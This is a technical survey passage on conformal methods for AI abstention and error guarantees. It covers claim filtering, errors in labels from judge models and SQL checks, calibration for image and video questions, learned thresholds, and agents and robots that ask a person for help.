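In June 2026, Emmenegger and colleagues published a method that filters complete answers instead of cutting them up. It draws many answers, and a second model scores each claim in an answer on the assumption that the previous claims are correct. The product of these scores is the answer's overall score. The system discards answers that score below a threshold τ and picks at random from the rest.

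One option in this draw is always "I don't know", which never counts as an error. It has a fixed weight β, while the sampled answers share the remaining 1 − β equally before any are discarded. If a share s of the answers passes the threshold, the system abstains with probability

β / (β + (1 − β)s).

With 20 answers and β = 0.1, the system abstains 10% of the time if all pass, 31% if five pass, 69% if one passes, and 100% if none pass. The fixed weight keeps the calculation well defined when no answer passes, but it also makes the system abstain on one in ten of even the easiest questions.

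Calibration chooses τ so that the probability of returning an answer with a false claim is at most α. The usual proof assumes that this probability never rises as the threshold gets stricter, but here it can. Suppose 10 of 20 answers pass, five right and five wrong, and a slightly higher τ removes only the right ones. The chance of returning a wrong answer then rises from 41% to 69%. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore use the highest value at the current threshold or any stricter one. This fix works here because right answers do not reduce the loss, but it fails for the error rate among returned answers.

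The finite-sample guarantee applies when the system picks from a fixed number of sampled answers, as it did in the experiments. A more efficient method samples directly from the adjusted distribution, but the guarantee then holds only in the limit of many samples per calibration question.

The experiments compared this method with plain claim filtering on Llama-3.3-70B, a model from late 2024. Both methods met their targets. On MATH, claim filtering produced mostly incomplete solutions once the target for correctness reached about 60%. At high targets, the new method reached the right final answer more often than claim filtering, and when it did answer, its solutions became more complete as the target rose. The comparison did not include the graph-based filter, which addresses the same weakness.

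On biographies, the ranking of the two methods depended on whether abstentions were included. When the new method gave an answer, the judge, GPT-5.4, rated it more complete and helpful than the output of claim filtering. With abstentions included, claim filtering scored higher, because the judge rated a heavily cut biography above "I don't know". The new method's answers were also slightly more likely to contain false claims. Both methods' guarantees count abstentions as correct, so abstaining more often leaves room for more errors in the answers given. No human readers rated the outputs, so it is unclear which people would prefer.

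### One question, several outputs

Suppose someone asks where the composer studied. The right answer is Berlin, but the model answers Leipzig. The table shows what each method might return in two cases. In the first, seven of ten further samples are Leipzig, two are Berlin and one is Vienna. In the second, all ten are Leipzig. The example uses invented cut-offs and assumes that the calibrated stopping rule for the growing set allows ten samples.

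| Method | Seven of ten say Leipzig | All ten say Leipzig | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match count, λ = 8 | "I don't know" | Leipzig | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
| Growing set, with Vienna rejected | Leipzig or Berlin | Leipzig | Sets without an acceptable answer |
| Ranked list with a slot, M = 2 | Leipzig or Berlin | Leipzig, or none of the sampled answers | Misses without a warning |
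| "Everything Else", cut-off 0.85 | Leipzig or Berlin | Leipzig | Sets with neither the right answer nor the label |
| Claim filter, cut-off 0.8 | A biography that doesn't say where she studied | A biography that says Leipzig | Outputs with at least one false claim |

When the samples disagree, the choice of method depends on who uses the output. A program that must act on a single answer can use the match count. A set that includes Berlin is more informative than a refusal, but only for a person who can check both cities. The claim filter suits someone who wanted a general biography and doesn't mind losing a detail, but it gives nothing to someone who asked this particular question.

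When the samples all agree on Leipzig, only the ranked list avoids a silent error, by issuing the same warning on every unanimous question. The other methods can still work while such errors are rare. If the errors affect clearly more than a share α of questions, the match count forces the system to abstain on everything, "Everything Else" enters every set, a claim filter that scores claims by agreement deletes every claim, and no stopping rule for the growing set can meet its target. More samples from the same model would not help. The system needs a confidence score that can separate a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one, such as one based on the model's internal representations, as in the work of Xu and colleagues.

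## Who decides whether an answer was right

Every method so far needs calibration answers that already carry a mark of right or wrong, or of harmful or harmless for an agent's action. The *label source*, which supplies these marks, can be a reference answer, a program, a judge model or an expert. All of them make mistakes, and the guarantees limit error only as the label source defines it. For joint error,

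true joint error = measured joint error + wrong answers marked right − right answers marked wrong,

where the last two terms count only answers the system gives, as shares of all questions. Suppose a system answers 600 of 1,000 questions and a judge model marks 100 of those answers wrong, which just meets a 10% target. If 40 of the 500 answers marked right are really wrong, and 10 of the 100 marked wrong are really right, the system gave 130 wrong answers. Its joint error is 13%, and its error among answers is 21.7% instead of 16.7%. More calibration cases would not help, because the judge would make the same kinds of mistake on them.

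### Three checks on the same database queries

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured this effect in systems that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They used the 508 questions of the Spider-Realistic benchmark and four SQL models built on the Qwen family. Each model wrote 50 queries per question. The system grouped the queries that returned the same result, answered with a query from the largest group, and used that group's share of the queries as its confidence score. The researchers used conformal risk control on half of the questions to set a threshold to keep joint error at 10%, then tested it on the other half. They repeated this over 200 random splits.

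The usual way to label a query is to run it and a reference query on the one database that comes with the benchmark, and compare the results. This can be too lenient, because if the question asks for the weight of the youngest dog, a query for the weight of the youngest pet passes when that pet is a dog. A stricter check runs both queries on 24 to 59 more databases with the same structure but different contents, and requires the results to agree on all of them.

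The suite raised the measured joint error for all four models, by 3.11 to 10.23 percentage points. In a second test, on databases absent from the calibration half, the smallest rise was 2.73 points. Two SQL experts then judged all 1,028 distinct answers that two of the models gave in one run. They had to run each query, and they did not see the reference query, the confidence score or the result of either check. They agreed on whether the answer was right or wrong in 97.9% of cases. The table shows the joint error at the threshold set using the single-database labels.

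| Model | Single database | Suite | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

The system's reported error rate met the 10% target, but the system gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as the target allowed. The expert figures depend somewhat on how ambiguous questions are counted, but the true error rate was at least 6 percentage points above the reported one under all nine conventions that Liu and colleagues tried.

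The experts found that 15% to 18% of the answers the suite accepted were wrong, and over 60% of those it rejected were right. Some false rejections came from faulty reference queries. One searched for a student's name in lower case although the database stores it with capitals, so it found nothing, and the suite rejected a model's correct phone number. Liu and colleagues estimate from a separate expert audit that 17.5% of the questions have a faulty reference query.

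Reviewing only the answers that the suite had rejected, and not those it had accepted, would have been misleading because it could only lower the measured error. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed every rejected answer and found real errors in only 35% of them. Correcting the labels put the joint error for Kwai-32B at 4.8%, which made the system look too cautious.

### When one check supplies both the score and the labels

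In the usual setup, the single database also determines how queries are grouped to compute the confidence score. Suppose 30 of the 50 queries omit a necessary condition and 15 include it, but the condition doesn't change the result on that database. All 45 fall into one group, so the confidence is 0.9, and the answer counts as right. On the suite, they split into groups of 30 and 15, so the confidence is 0.6, and the answer counts as wrong.

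Liu and colleagues computed four agreement scores with both kinds of grouping. In all 16 combinations of score and model, the AUROC was higher with labels from the check that formed the groups. When measured with the suite's labels, grouping with the suite instead of the single database raised the main score's AUROC by 9.2 points for Kwai-32B and 8.3 for XiYan-32B. With the experts' labels, the gains were 7.0 and 1.5 points, and the 1.5-point gain could be due to chance. Using the same check for grouping and labeling did not cause the understated joint error, however, since two scores that used only word probabilities understated it by similar amounts.

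Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' earlier result on Temporal Sequences has a similar weakness, because they used Gemini Pro's similarity ratings both to compute the match count and to decide whether an answer matched the reference. This may have favored the match count over log-probability, though the experiment cannot show by how much.

### When noisy labels make a guarantee cautious, and when they make it false

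Label mistakes can also raise coverage above the target. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) used a set of photographs in which about 50 people had labelled each image. The method was calibrated on one person's label for each image, which differed from the majority's about 5% of the time. The prediction sets contained the majority's label about 93% of the time, against a target of 90%. A mistaken label usually has a high nonconformity score, which raises the cut-off and makes the sets larger.

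How labeling mistakes affect coverage depends on their direction. Coverage fell in a simulation where the noise relabeled the rarest class as the most common one, as when a doctor overlooks a rare abnormality. Einbinder and colleagues also prove that for any label noise there is a nonconformity score for which the noise lowers coverage.

Random errors in the calibration labels mostly make a system answer less often. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of their calibration labels at random, the answer rate fell from 84.9% to 8.5%, and the system no longer exceeded its error target. With 10% of labels flipped, even a flawless set of answers appears to be 10% wrong, so a 10% target leaves no margin for real errors. *SCOPE* (2026), which covers models that compare two answers, and *IntroConformal* (2026), which covers image descriptions, report the same pattern.

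*Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) describes how to correct for label flips when they are uniform and their rate is known. Suppose 10% of labels are random draws from ten classes, and at some cut-off the sets hold three classes on average and contain the recorded label 84% of the time. A random label falls in the set 30% of the time, so coverage of the true label is (0.84 − 0.10 × 0.30) / 0.90, or 90%.

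Real label sources rarely err at random. Let a be the share of right answers that a check rejects, b the share of wrong answers it accepts, and e the true error rate. The check reports too little error when the wrong answers it accepts outnumber the right ones it rejects, so when e·b > (1 − e)·a, or

e > a / (a + b).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same break-even point in terms of accuracy. If a check rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, the error rate it measures matches the true rate at 25%, is too high below that point and is too low above it. So a check that accepts many wrong answers can still overstate error at a 10% target, provided it also rejects enough right ones.

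### Judge models as label sources

Current judge models are accurate when they can compare an answer with a reference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models grade 600 answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. That figure is partly circular, because most of the labels they were scored against came from the judges' own majority verdict.

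Two judge models with similar accuracy made opposite mistakes. On 124 answers where nearly all the judges agreed, every mistake by GPT-5.5 was a false rejection and every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false acceptance. The answers came from another Gemini model, which may have made Gemini 3.7 Flash more lenient. If a judge errs on 3.5% of all cases, always by accepting wrong answers, and the system gives all of those answers, then a measured joint error of 10% means the system actually gave wrong answers in 13.5% of cases. On the 47 most disputed answers, switching to another judge model changed the verdict 36.5% of the time.

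How closely a language model's grades agree with people's varies by task. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same labels as human annotators for 90% to 93% of answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which describes an assistant for questions about student policies, GPT-5.4 gave answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave them 1.24. Agreement between the two was only 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

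Judges that see only a reference answer tend to be too strict, because reference answers are often incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen compared several graders with human fact-checkers on questions from search queries and trivia in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). They also built a grader that consults retrieved facts when the reference answer isn't enough to decide whether a response is right. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives comparable figures for a judge model on legal questions. The table compares these results with those from the SQL suite and includes break-even points calculated from the published rates.

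| Check | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Understates error above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 82% | 1% | 99% |
| Judge with references, search and trivia | 20% | 3% | 88% |
| Judge with references, law | 15% | 3% | 82% |
| Grader with retrieved facts | 8% | 7% | 53% |
| SQL suite, Kwai-32B | 19% | 56% | 26% |
| SQL suite, XiYan-32B | 10% | 77% | 11% |

The last two rows show why the suite erred in opposite directions for the two models. The experts found about 20% of each model's answers wrong, which is below Kwai-32B's break-even point and above XiYan-32B's. For a system that abstains, the relevant rates are those among its confident answers, which may differ from the rates over all answers.

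Labeling answers too strictly can make a system withhold right ones. In a pilot by Feng and colleagues, exact match marked 42% of right answers as wrong. The researchers used these labels to choose between ways of adjusting a model's stated confidence. At a threshold of 0.8, the chosen adjustments led the system to give 57 fewer right answers per 100 than the unadjusted confidence did, while withholding only 8 more wrong ones. On a fresh set of questions, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

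### Correcting the estimate with expert labels

A developer can combine many cheap labels with a few expert ones. In *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024) first estimate the error using cheap labels on a large sample. On a small sample with both kinds of label, they measure how much the error changes when expert labels replace the cheap ones, and add that change to the first estimate.

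Suppose a judge model estimates joint error at 8% on 5,000 cases. On 300 other cases, experts find 36 wrong answers (12%), while the judge marks 27 as wrong (9%). The judge's rate is 3 percentage points too low on those 300 cases, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 3% = 11%. The developer then adds a margin for chance and tests thresholds in a fixed order, as with expert labels alone. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided both samples are independent draws from the cases the system will face.

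The correction is useful only if the judge agrees with the experts often enough. If they disagree on 5% of the 300 cases, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 600 expert labels. If they disagree on more than about 10%, the 300 expert labels alone give a more precise estimate. In an image-classification experiment, pooling machine-made labels with true ones produced prediction sets that missed their coverage target, while the corrected method with a finite-sample bound met it.

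Lee and colleagues instead estimate a and b from expert labels and solve for the true accuracy. Their estimate stays valid when the share of right answers changes, provided a and b don't. In one of their examples, it took about 200 expert labels to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide, which is still too wide to check a 10% target. On a benchmark of chatbot comparisons, none of the judges they tested was accurate enough to beat using the human labels directly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one model's correction to another can reverse a comparison between models, so developers can't safely share corrections.

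### Calibrating the match threshold

When reference answers exist, the label often comes from a *match function*, which marks an answer right if its similarity to the reference reaches a threshold β. Raising β never increases the number of wrong answers the function accepts, so Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use conformal risk control to choose β. If the expected share of wrong answers accepted is at most some limit, then on average the true error is at most the measured error plus that limit.

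For each dataset, 100 pairs of answers and references were checked by hand. On TriviaQA, counting a match when the answer contained at least half of the reference's words produced no mistakes. Adding one for the unseen case gives a limit of 1/101, or about 1 percentage point, on the error that wrong matches can add. The same rule made 13 mistakes on the longer answers of Temporal Sequences. Gemini Pro's similarity rating, with a threshold of 7 out of 10, made four mistakes on that dataset, which gives a limit of about 5 points. A 10% target there therefore guarantees a true joint error of at most about 15%. Tightening this bound requires a better similarity rating or, if the rating makes few mistakes, more pairs checked by hand.

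### Judges that abstain, and reports under two checks

A judge model can have its own abstention threshold. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates one on human labels to limit the error rate among the judge's verdicts. If the judge's confidence is too low, it searches the web, and if its confidence is still too low, it leaves the case to a person. Someone has to label these cases, because dropping them would make the calibration set easier than the questions the system will face.

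Liu and colleagues recommend reporting the error under two label sources, and testing an agreement score with labels from a different check than the one used to group the answers. This takes little extra work if a second check already exists, but the true error may lie outside the range of the two results. For XiYan-32B, the two automated checks gave errors of 9.9% and 13.0%, while the experts' labels gave 20.0%. An expert audit has to include both accepted and rejected answers, but not all of them. Feng and colleagues had people label every answer on which their grader disagreed with any of three judge models, plus a random sample of the rest, which they weighted to represent the answers left out.

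## Questions about images

Suppose someone asks what color the kettle is in a photo of a kitchen, and the model answers "silver". It may have misread a white kettle in poor light, it may have named the usual color of kettles without using the photo, or there may be no kettle in the photo. A closer look could correct the misreading, but it would not help a model that doesn't use the photo, and if there is no kettle, the system should abstain. A single confidence score does not distinguish between these three causes.

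Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, tested five open-weight vision-language models, which take both images and text, on questions about medical images. When they replaced each image with a black one, the models failed 61% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. They still answered the rest correctly, some of them by guessing on multiple-choice questions.

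On one benchmark, the researchers also swapped each image for three unrelated photos and picked out the answers that never changed. These answers were less accurate than the others, so a good confidence score should have been about 1.7 percentage points lower on them. Only one of nine scores was clearly lower, the probability the model gave when asked whether its own answer was right. Scores from two probes trained on the models' internal states were about two points higher on these answers.

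A confidence score can rank errors fairly well without using the image. On SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays and other scans, a classifier given only the question and its category had an AUROC of 0.79. The best probe trained on everyday photos reached 0.70, though only the classifier was trained on SLAKE.

### Multiple-choice questions

Split conformal prediction works unchanged on multiple-choice questions about images, because the rank argument does not depend on the type of input. Even a model that ignored the images would reach 90% coverage, but its prediction sets would be large.

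In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compared 18 vision-language models on six datasets at a 90% coverage target. The table shows the average set size for two open-weight models when the nonconformity score is 1 minus the option's probability.

| Dataset | InternVL3-8B, accuracy | Set size | LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 90% | 1.0 | 53% | 2.5 |
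| AI2D (labelled diagrams) | 82% | 1.3 | 49% | 3.0 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 58% | 2.5 | 35% | 3.6 |
| WorldMedQA-V (medical images) | 50% | 3.5 | 28% | 4.7 |
| MMMU-Pro (a harder MMMU) | 31% | 6.8 | 11% | 9.2 |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 30% | 4.0 | 18% | 5.0 |

On ScienceQA, InternVL3-8B was right about 90% of the time, so its preferred answer alone nearly met the coverage target. Under the single-candidate rule, it would rarely abstain, and about one answer in ten would be wrong. On MMMU-Pro, the same rule would make both models abstain on most questions.

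Azad and colleagues conclude that larger models express uncertainty better, but this depends on the score. With the simple score above, sets from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 3.6 options, against 4.0 for the 3-billion-parameter version. Another common score adds up the probabilities of all options at least as likely as the candidate. With that score, the larger model's sets were slightly bigger, averaging 4.6 options against 4.4. Coverage was slightly below 90% in a few combinations, as expected with single random splits.

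A model's scores can also change when someone rewords the prompt. Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, score each option several times and favor those that stay near the top. This makes it less likely that an option with a low average but a wide spread will beat a better one by luck, as can sometimes happen. The new ranking is still a nonconformity score, so the coverage guarantee holds. The prediction sets shrank when the variation was informative and stayed about the same size when there was little variation.

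### Open answers about videos

For open-ended answers, *Sample then Identify* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calibrates two numbers, one of which is how many answers to sample. For each calibration question, the method counts how many tries the model takes to produce an acceptable answer. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.10, the number to sample is the 90th smallest of these counts. If that is six, the system samples six answers to every new question, and there is at least a 90% chance that one or more is acceptable.

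The other number is the minimum number of times an answer must appear among the samples to stay in the set. If this step removes the acceptable answer at most 10% of the time when the samples contain one, the total miss rate is at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

The method assumes that the model eventually gives an acceptable answer to every calibration question. When a question cannot be answered from the video, the only acceptable reply may be an abstention, which the model might never produce. If a developer drops such questions from the calibration set, the guarantee covers only questions like those that remain.

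Wang and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on four datasets of questions about videos. On one dataset, four open models had miss rates between 17.7% and 18.1%, just under the 19% limit. Gemini 1.5 Pro's miss rate varied with the size of the prediction set and peaked at 20.7%, which a marginal guarantee permits. Measuring how closely the samples agreed in meaning, instead of counting identical answers, lowered the peak to 16.7%.

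There is even less evidence on audio. Wang and colleagues muted random parts of the soundtrack for two small models and found that sound improved accuracy somewhat and changed the size of the prediction sets. They did not test whether a threshold calibrated with sound remains valid without it. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) raises the broader objection that conformal methods limit average risk but do not show whether a particular video contains enough evidence for an answer.

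### Checking a description claim by claim

A description of a photo usually mixes true and false claims, so a system can abstain on some claims and keep the rest, as claim filters do for text. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies such a filter to images. In its tests on scene descriptions, 87.8% of the responses from LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, contained errors, so the filter had to delete many claims. On photos from the MSCOCO collection, *IntroConformal* cut the same model's abstention rate from 57% with that filter to 25% by using a better score, based on signals from the model itself instead of an external checker.

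Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, use a score that depends directly on the image. Let ℓ be the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of a claim. The score is

ℓ(with the photo) − ℓ(with a black image).

If a photo shows a kite, removing the photo should make the model assign a much lower probability to "there is a kite". The probability should change little if the model produced the kite from patterns learned in training.

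When a score is borderline, the system can also check five enlarged, overlapping crops of the photo. It then replaces ℓ(with the photo) with the highest value among the full photo and the five crops. In one example, a small kite scored 0.08 on the full photo but 1.30 after a crop enlarged it.

The threshold also has to change, because taking the highest of six values can only raise a score, even for a false claim. Xu and colleagues therefore run the whole procedure, including the further looks, on the calibration claims and choose the threshold from the resulting scores. In the kite example, the threshold rose from 0.16 to 0.49.

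The rule for when to look again must also be independent of the calibration set. If "borderline" meant the middle third of the calibration scores, for instance, each calibration claim would affect how the system treated the others. Xu and colleagues set the limits in advance as fixed numbers.

### The certified and the practical version

The certified version bounds the error among the claims it keeps by testing 17 thresholds fixed in advance. It uses the Clopper–Pearson bound and divides δ = 0.10 by 17. If it also chooses among seven definitions of "borderline", it has to divide δ by 7 × 17 = 119. The practical version tries every calibration score as a threshold and uses the full δ each time, without dividing it. Dong and Shinnou's algorithm has the same flaw.

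The table shows the share of claims that LLaVA-1.5 could keep in an experiment. Each of the 3,000 claims was that some object was present in a photo, and no two claims came from the same photo. The last column shows how many of 300 random splits had a test error above the target.

| Version | 5% target | 10% target | 20% target | Splits above target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further looks, certified | 14% | 23% | 28% | 0% |
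| Five further looks at every claim, certified | 7% | 22% | 41% | 0% |
| Further looks at borderline claims, certified | 6% | 32% | 42% | 0% |
| Further looks, practical | 32% | 43% | 52% | 11–21% |
| Further looks, old threshold | 47% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

Looking again clearly helped the certified version at the two looser targets but not at 5%, partly because of the larger correction. To pass at 5%, a threshold needs at least 101 kept claims with 17 tests and 139 with 119 tests, even with no errors. When Xu and colleagues applied the larger correction to the version without further looks, its share at 5% fell from 14% to 4%.

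The practical version kept many more claims, but it exceeded the target in more than the permitted 10% of splits. Chance variation in the test halves may explain part of the excess. The method failed every time when it kept the old threshold after looking again.

Xu and colleagues call abstention wasteful because, in a related test without further looks, the system had to withhold 82% of claims to keep the error at 5%. But half of the claims in that test were false by design, so by the formula for the minimum abstention rate, the system would have had to withhold 47% even with a score that perfectly separated true claims from false ones.

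The method was also useful on claims that LLaVA-1.5 made in its own descriptions, where 20.6% of the claims were false. At a 10% error target, the certified version kept 34% of the claims with further looks and 24% without. A perfect score could have kept 88%. At a 5% target, neither version could keep any claims. The test checked only whether the objects mentioned were present, not their colors, number or positions.

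Further looks take computing time, but the system can stop as soon as a claim passes the threshold, since another look cannot lower the score. In a version that used a second model to choose where to look, stopping early reduced the average number of looks from five to about four at a 10% target and to 3.2 at a 20% target, without changing any decision.

### When a second look does not help

Enlarging part of a photo helps with small objects but not with every kind of claim. For "the ball is left of the person", replacing the photo with a black image makes the true claim and its opposite less likely by about the same amount. The score's AUROC on such claims was 0.57, barely above chance. Xu and colleagues raised it to 0.77 by comparing the photo with its mirror image, in which a true claim about left and right becomes false. Turning photos upside down to check "above" and "below" did not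 work, probably because the model had seen few upside-down scenes.

For counts, colors and relative sizes, the AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.58 whatever the researchers tried. A certified system must therefore withhold nearly all such claims, unless the model makes so few mistakes that it needs no filter.

### Several claims from one image

If a photo is blurred, the model may get ten claims about it wrong. Those ten mistakes are weaker evidence of the model's general error rate than ten mistakes on ten different photos. Suppose a calibration set has 1,000 claims from 100 photos, and errors on the same photo have a correlation of 0.3. The set is then about as informative as 270 claims from separate photos, so a bound that treats all 1,000 claims as independent is too optimistic.

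Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured this effect on SLAKE, with five models answering each question and about 12 questions per image. They used one confidence probe and a 20% error target.

| What counts as one case | Share of answers the system may give |
|---|---|
| Each answer | 26.9% |
| Each question, with all five answers | 6.0% |
| Each image, with all its questions | 0% |

The threshold in the top row failed on the test data, where its error averaged over questions was 20.9%. Counting each question as a case is valid for new questions about the same images, but for new images, each image has to count as one case.

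Xu and colleagues avoid the problem in their certified results by using one randomly chosen claim per photo. Their larger comparison of four models uses several claims per photo and the practical version, so its results have no guarantee. When they repeated the comparison with one claim per photo, about 500 claims for each model, the certified version kept at most 4% of claims at a 10% target.

A developer can use all the claims by computing the share of wrong claims for each image and bounding the average share, for example with a betting bound. Both approaches weight every image equally, so a description with 20 claims counts the same as one with two.

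### Learned thresholds

A fixed target level is the same for a clear diagram and a blurred photo. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, which improves a system through trial and reward, to choose levels. The system has two conformal cut-offs, each with its own level. It usually gives one answer when its uncertainty is below the lower cut-off, a set of answers between the two, and no answer above the higher one. A small neural network proposes the two levels, and its reward rises with accuracy and falls with larger sets and more abstention. In a later version, *CAP* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), the network picks a level for each input.

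The gains over two standard conformal scores were considerable. For LLaVA-1.6-34B, the average AUROC on five image datasets was 0.80, compared with 0.74 and 0.71. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrank by about three quarters or more on average. The largest reported gain, 22 points of AUROC, came from a smaller model on one dataset, where AUROC rose from 0.34, well below chance, to 0.56. The other standard score reached 0.48 there, so the gain over it was only 8 points.

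Tayebati and colleagues also report coverage of at least 90% throughout, but their measure counts an abstention as a success when the answer would have been wrong. Suppose a system abstains on 300 of 1,000 questions, all of which it would have answered wrongly, and its output contains the right answer on 600 of the other 700. Its coverage is 90% by this measure, but only 86% of the outputs it gave contain the right answer.

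The usual guarantee does not hold when the error level varies by case. Suppose 500 of 1,000 photos are blurred and all misses are on those 500. A 5% level then misses the right answer on 50 photos, and a 15% level on 150. A policy that uses 15% for blurred photos and 5% for clear ones has an average level of 10%, but it misses on 150 photos, or 15%.

In the first version, the reward also came from results on a test set, so coverage measured on the same cases would overstate true coverage. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies may distort the guarantees. *CAP* adds a theorem that measured coverage is a reliable estimate of the policy's true coverage, but the theorem does not ensure that true coverage is 90%. The 90% is therefore an observed result. To turn it into a guarantee, a developer could freeze the policy and apply a Clopper–Pearson bound to its results on fresh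 labelled cases.

### Deciding whether to collect more data

Sometimes the extra evidence is a different kind of data rather than another look at the photo. Identifying an insect from its DNA is more accurate than from a photo, but it costs more and may require killing the insect. In *What You See is (Usually) What You Get*, Bahng, Donnelly and colleagues (2025) built a system that decides when the DNA is unnecessary.

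The full system gives each species a weighted average of an image score and a DNA score. Before any DNA test, the image model predicts the DNA scores, and split conformal prediction puts a margin of error around each prediction. The system then considers the worst case, in which the leading species gets the lowest DNA score within its margin and every other species gets the highest within its own. If the leading species still has the highest average, the system skips the test.

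At α = 0.05, the system skipped the DNA test for 40% of insects. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was 97.3%, compared with 97.6% when it always used DNA and 79% for a similar model that used only photos.

The margins concern whether the DNA would change the system's answer, not whether that answer is right. They are also too narrow for a strict guarantee, because each of the 516 species has its own 5% chance of falling outside its margin. A simple Bonferroni correction would need at least 10,319 calibration insects. Bahng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for this, but they found that skipping the DNA test changed the answer far less often than α allowed, except at the strictest level. They also calibrated on their validation set. If they used that set to tune the model as well, the calibration insects are not exchangeable with new ones.

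### Limiting the loss of right answers

Most guarantees for abstention limit how many wrong answers a system gives, but *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) instead limits how many right answers it withholds. The questions are multiple-choice with a "none of the above" option, and about half are unanswerable because the right option is missing or because the options or the image do not fit the question. A probe estimates whether each question is answerable. If its score is too low, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above".

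Zhang sets the threshold based on how many correct answers the system may lose on the calibration set. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions.

| Method | Right answers lost | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 55% |
| Probe, no losses allowed in calibration | 0 | 62% |
| Probe, up to 0.5% lost in calibration | 8 | 74% |
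| Further training on abstention | 140 | 87% |
| Probe at its default threshold | 298 | 92% |

Further training also corrected 33 wrong answers, which the probe cannot do because it only replaces answers with "none of the above".

When no losses are allowed, a rank argument guarantees a limit on the chance of losing right answers on new images. Zhang divides the calibration images into 183 groups and sets the threshold no higher than the lowest score of any right answer. A new group can lose a right answer only if one of its right answers scores lower than every right answer in the 183 groups, which happens with probability at most 1/184, or 0.54%. The 0.5% setting has no such guarantee, although it lost no right answers among 912 answerable questions about images from another source. Neither setting limits wrong answers, and with no losses allowed, the system still answered 38% of the unanswerable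 questions.

### Pooled thresholds and missing images

A hospital that uses one threshold for several models or types of image may lose many useful answers. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' study of five models, the best shared threshold allowed only 11.5% of answers on SLAKE with a 20% error target. With separate thresholds, the three most accurate models could each give 48% to 55% of their answers.

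Pooling different types of image can instead hide errors. The models were right on 61% of SLAKE's questions about scans but only 40% of a set of questions about pathology slides. The slides therefore need their own threshold. But without retraining on medical images, none of the nine scores gave a threshold that passed for the five models together, even with about 3,000 labelled questions about slides.

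Labels can also be used to train a better score. With 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions, training a new probe on half and calibrating it on the other half raised the pooled share of answers given from 6.8% to 37.6%. But with only 500 labels, Qwen3-VL-8B could give 48.7% of its answers when all the labels were used to calibrate the old probe, and 5.1% when half were used to train a new one. No method passed at a 5% target.

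Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn that a threshold may no longer be valid if the scanner, patients or style of question changes. A hospital also cannot rely on low confidence to reveal a missing image, because most of the scores did not fall when the answer did not depend on the image. Checking for missing or unreadable files before the model answers is safer.

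## Agents: from a single action to a whole run

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as taps on a screen, messages or tool calls. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs of 50 actions each, and 500 of the 50,000 actions are harmful, an error rate of 1% per action. Half of the runs contain a harmful action if each one falls in a different run, but only 1% do if the harmful actions are all the actions in ten runs.

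A developer therefore has to choose the unit a guarantee applies to. It can apply to one *proposed action*, much as the role-by-role thresholds for tool calls apply to single fields. It can apply to a *whole run*, limiting the probability that anything in the run goes wrong. Or it can apply to a *population of runs*, meaning all the results of an operation over many tasks, including those that people review or take over.

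### A robot that asks for help

If someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls, one of them metal, the robot should ask which one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) turns such decisions into multiple-choice questions. A language model writes four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth option for "not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. Split conformal prediction then removes the unlikely options. If one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks the right one or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

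This is the single-candidate rule with a person as the fallback. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot fails only when the set misses the right option, so 90% coverage gives a task completion rate of at least 90%. The guarantee does not account for the person's mistakes, which would lower that rate.

Ren and colleagues wanted the guarantee to hold for 99% of calibration sets, not just on average. With their 400 calibration scenarios, a 90% guarantee then requires a target of about 93%. In their experiments, the robot needed 10% to 24% less help than it did with the comparison methods.

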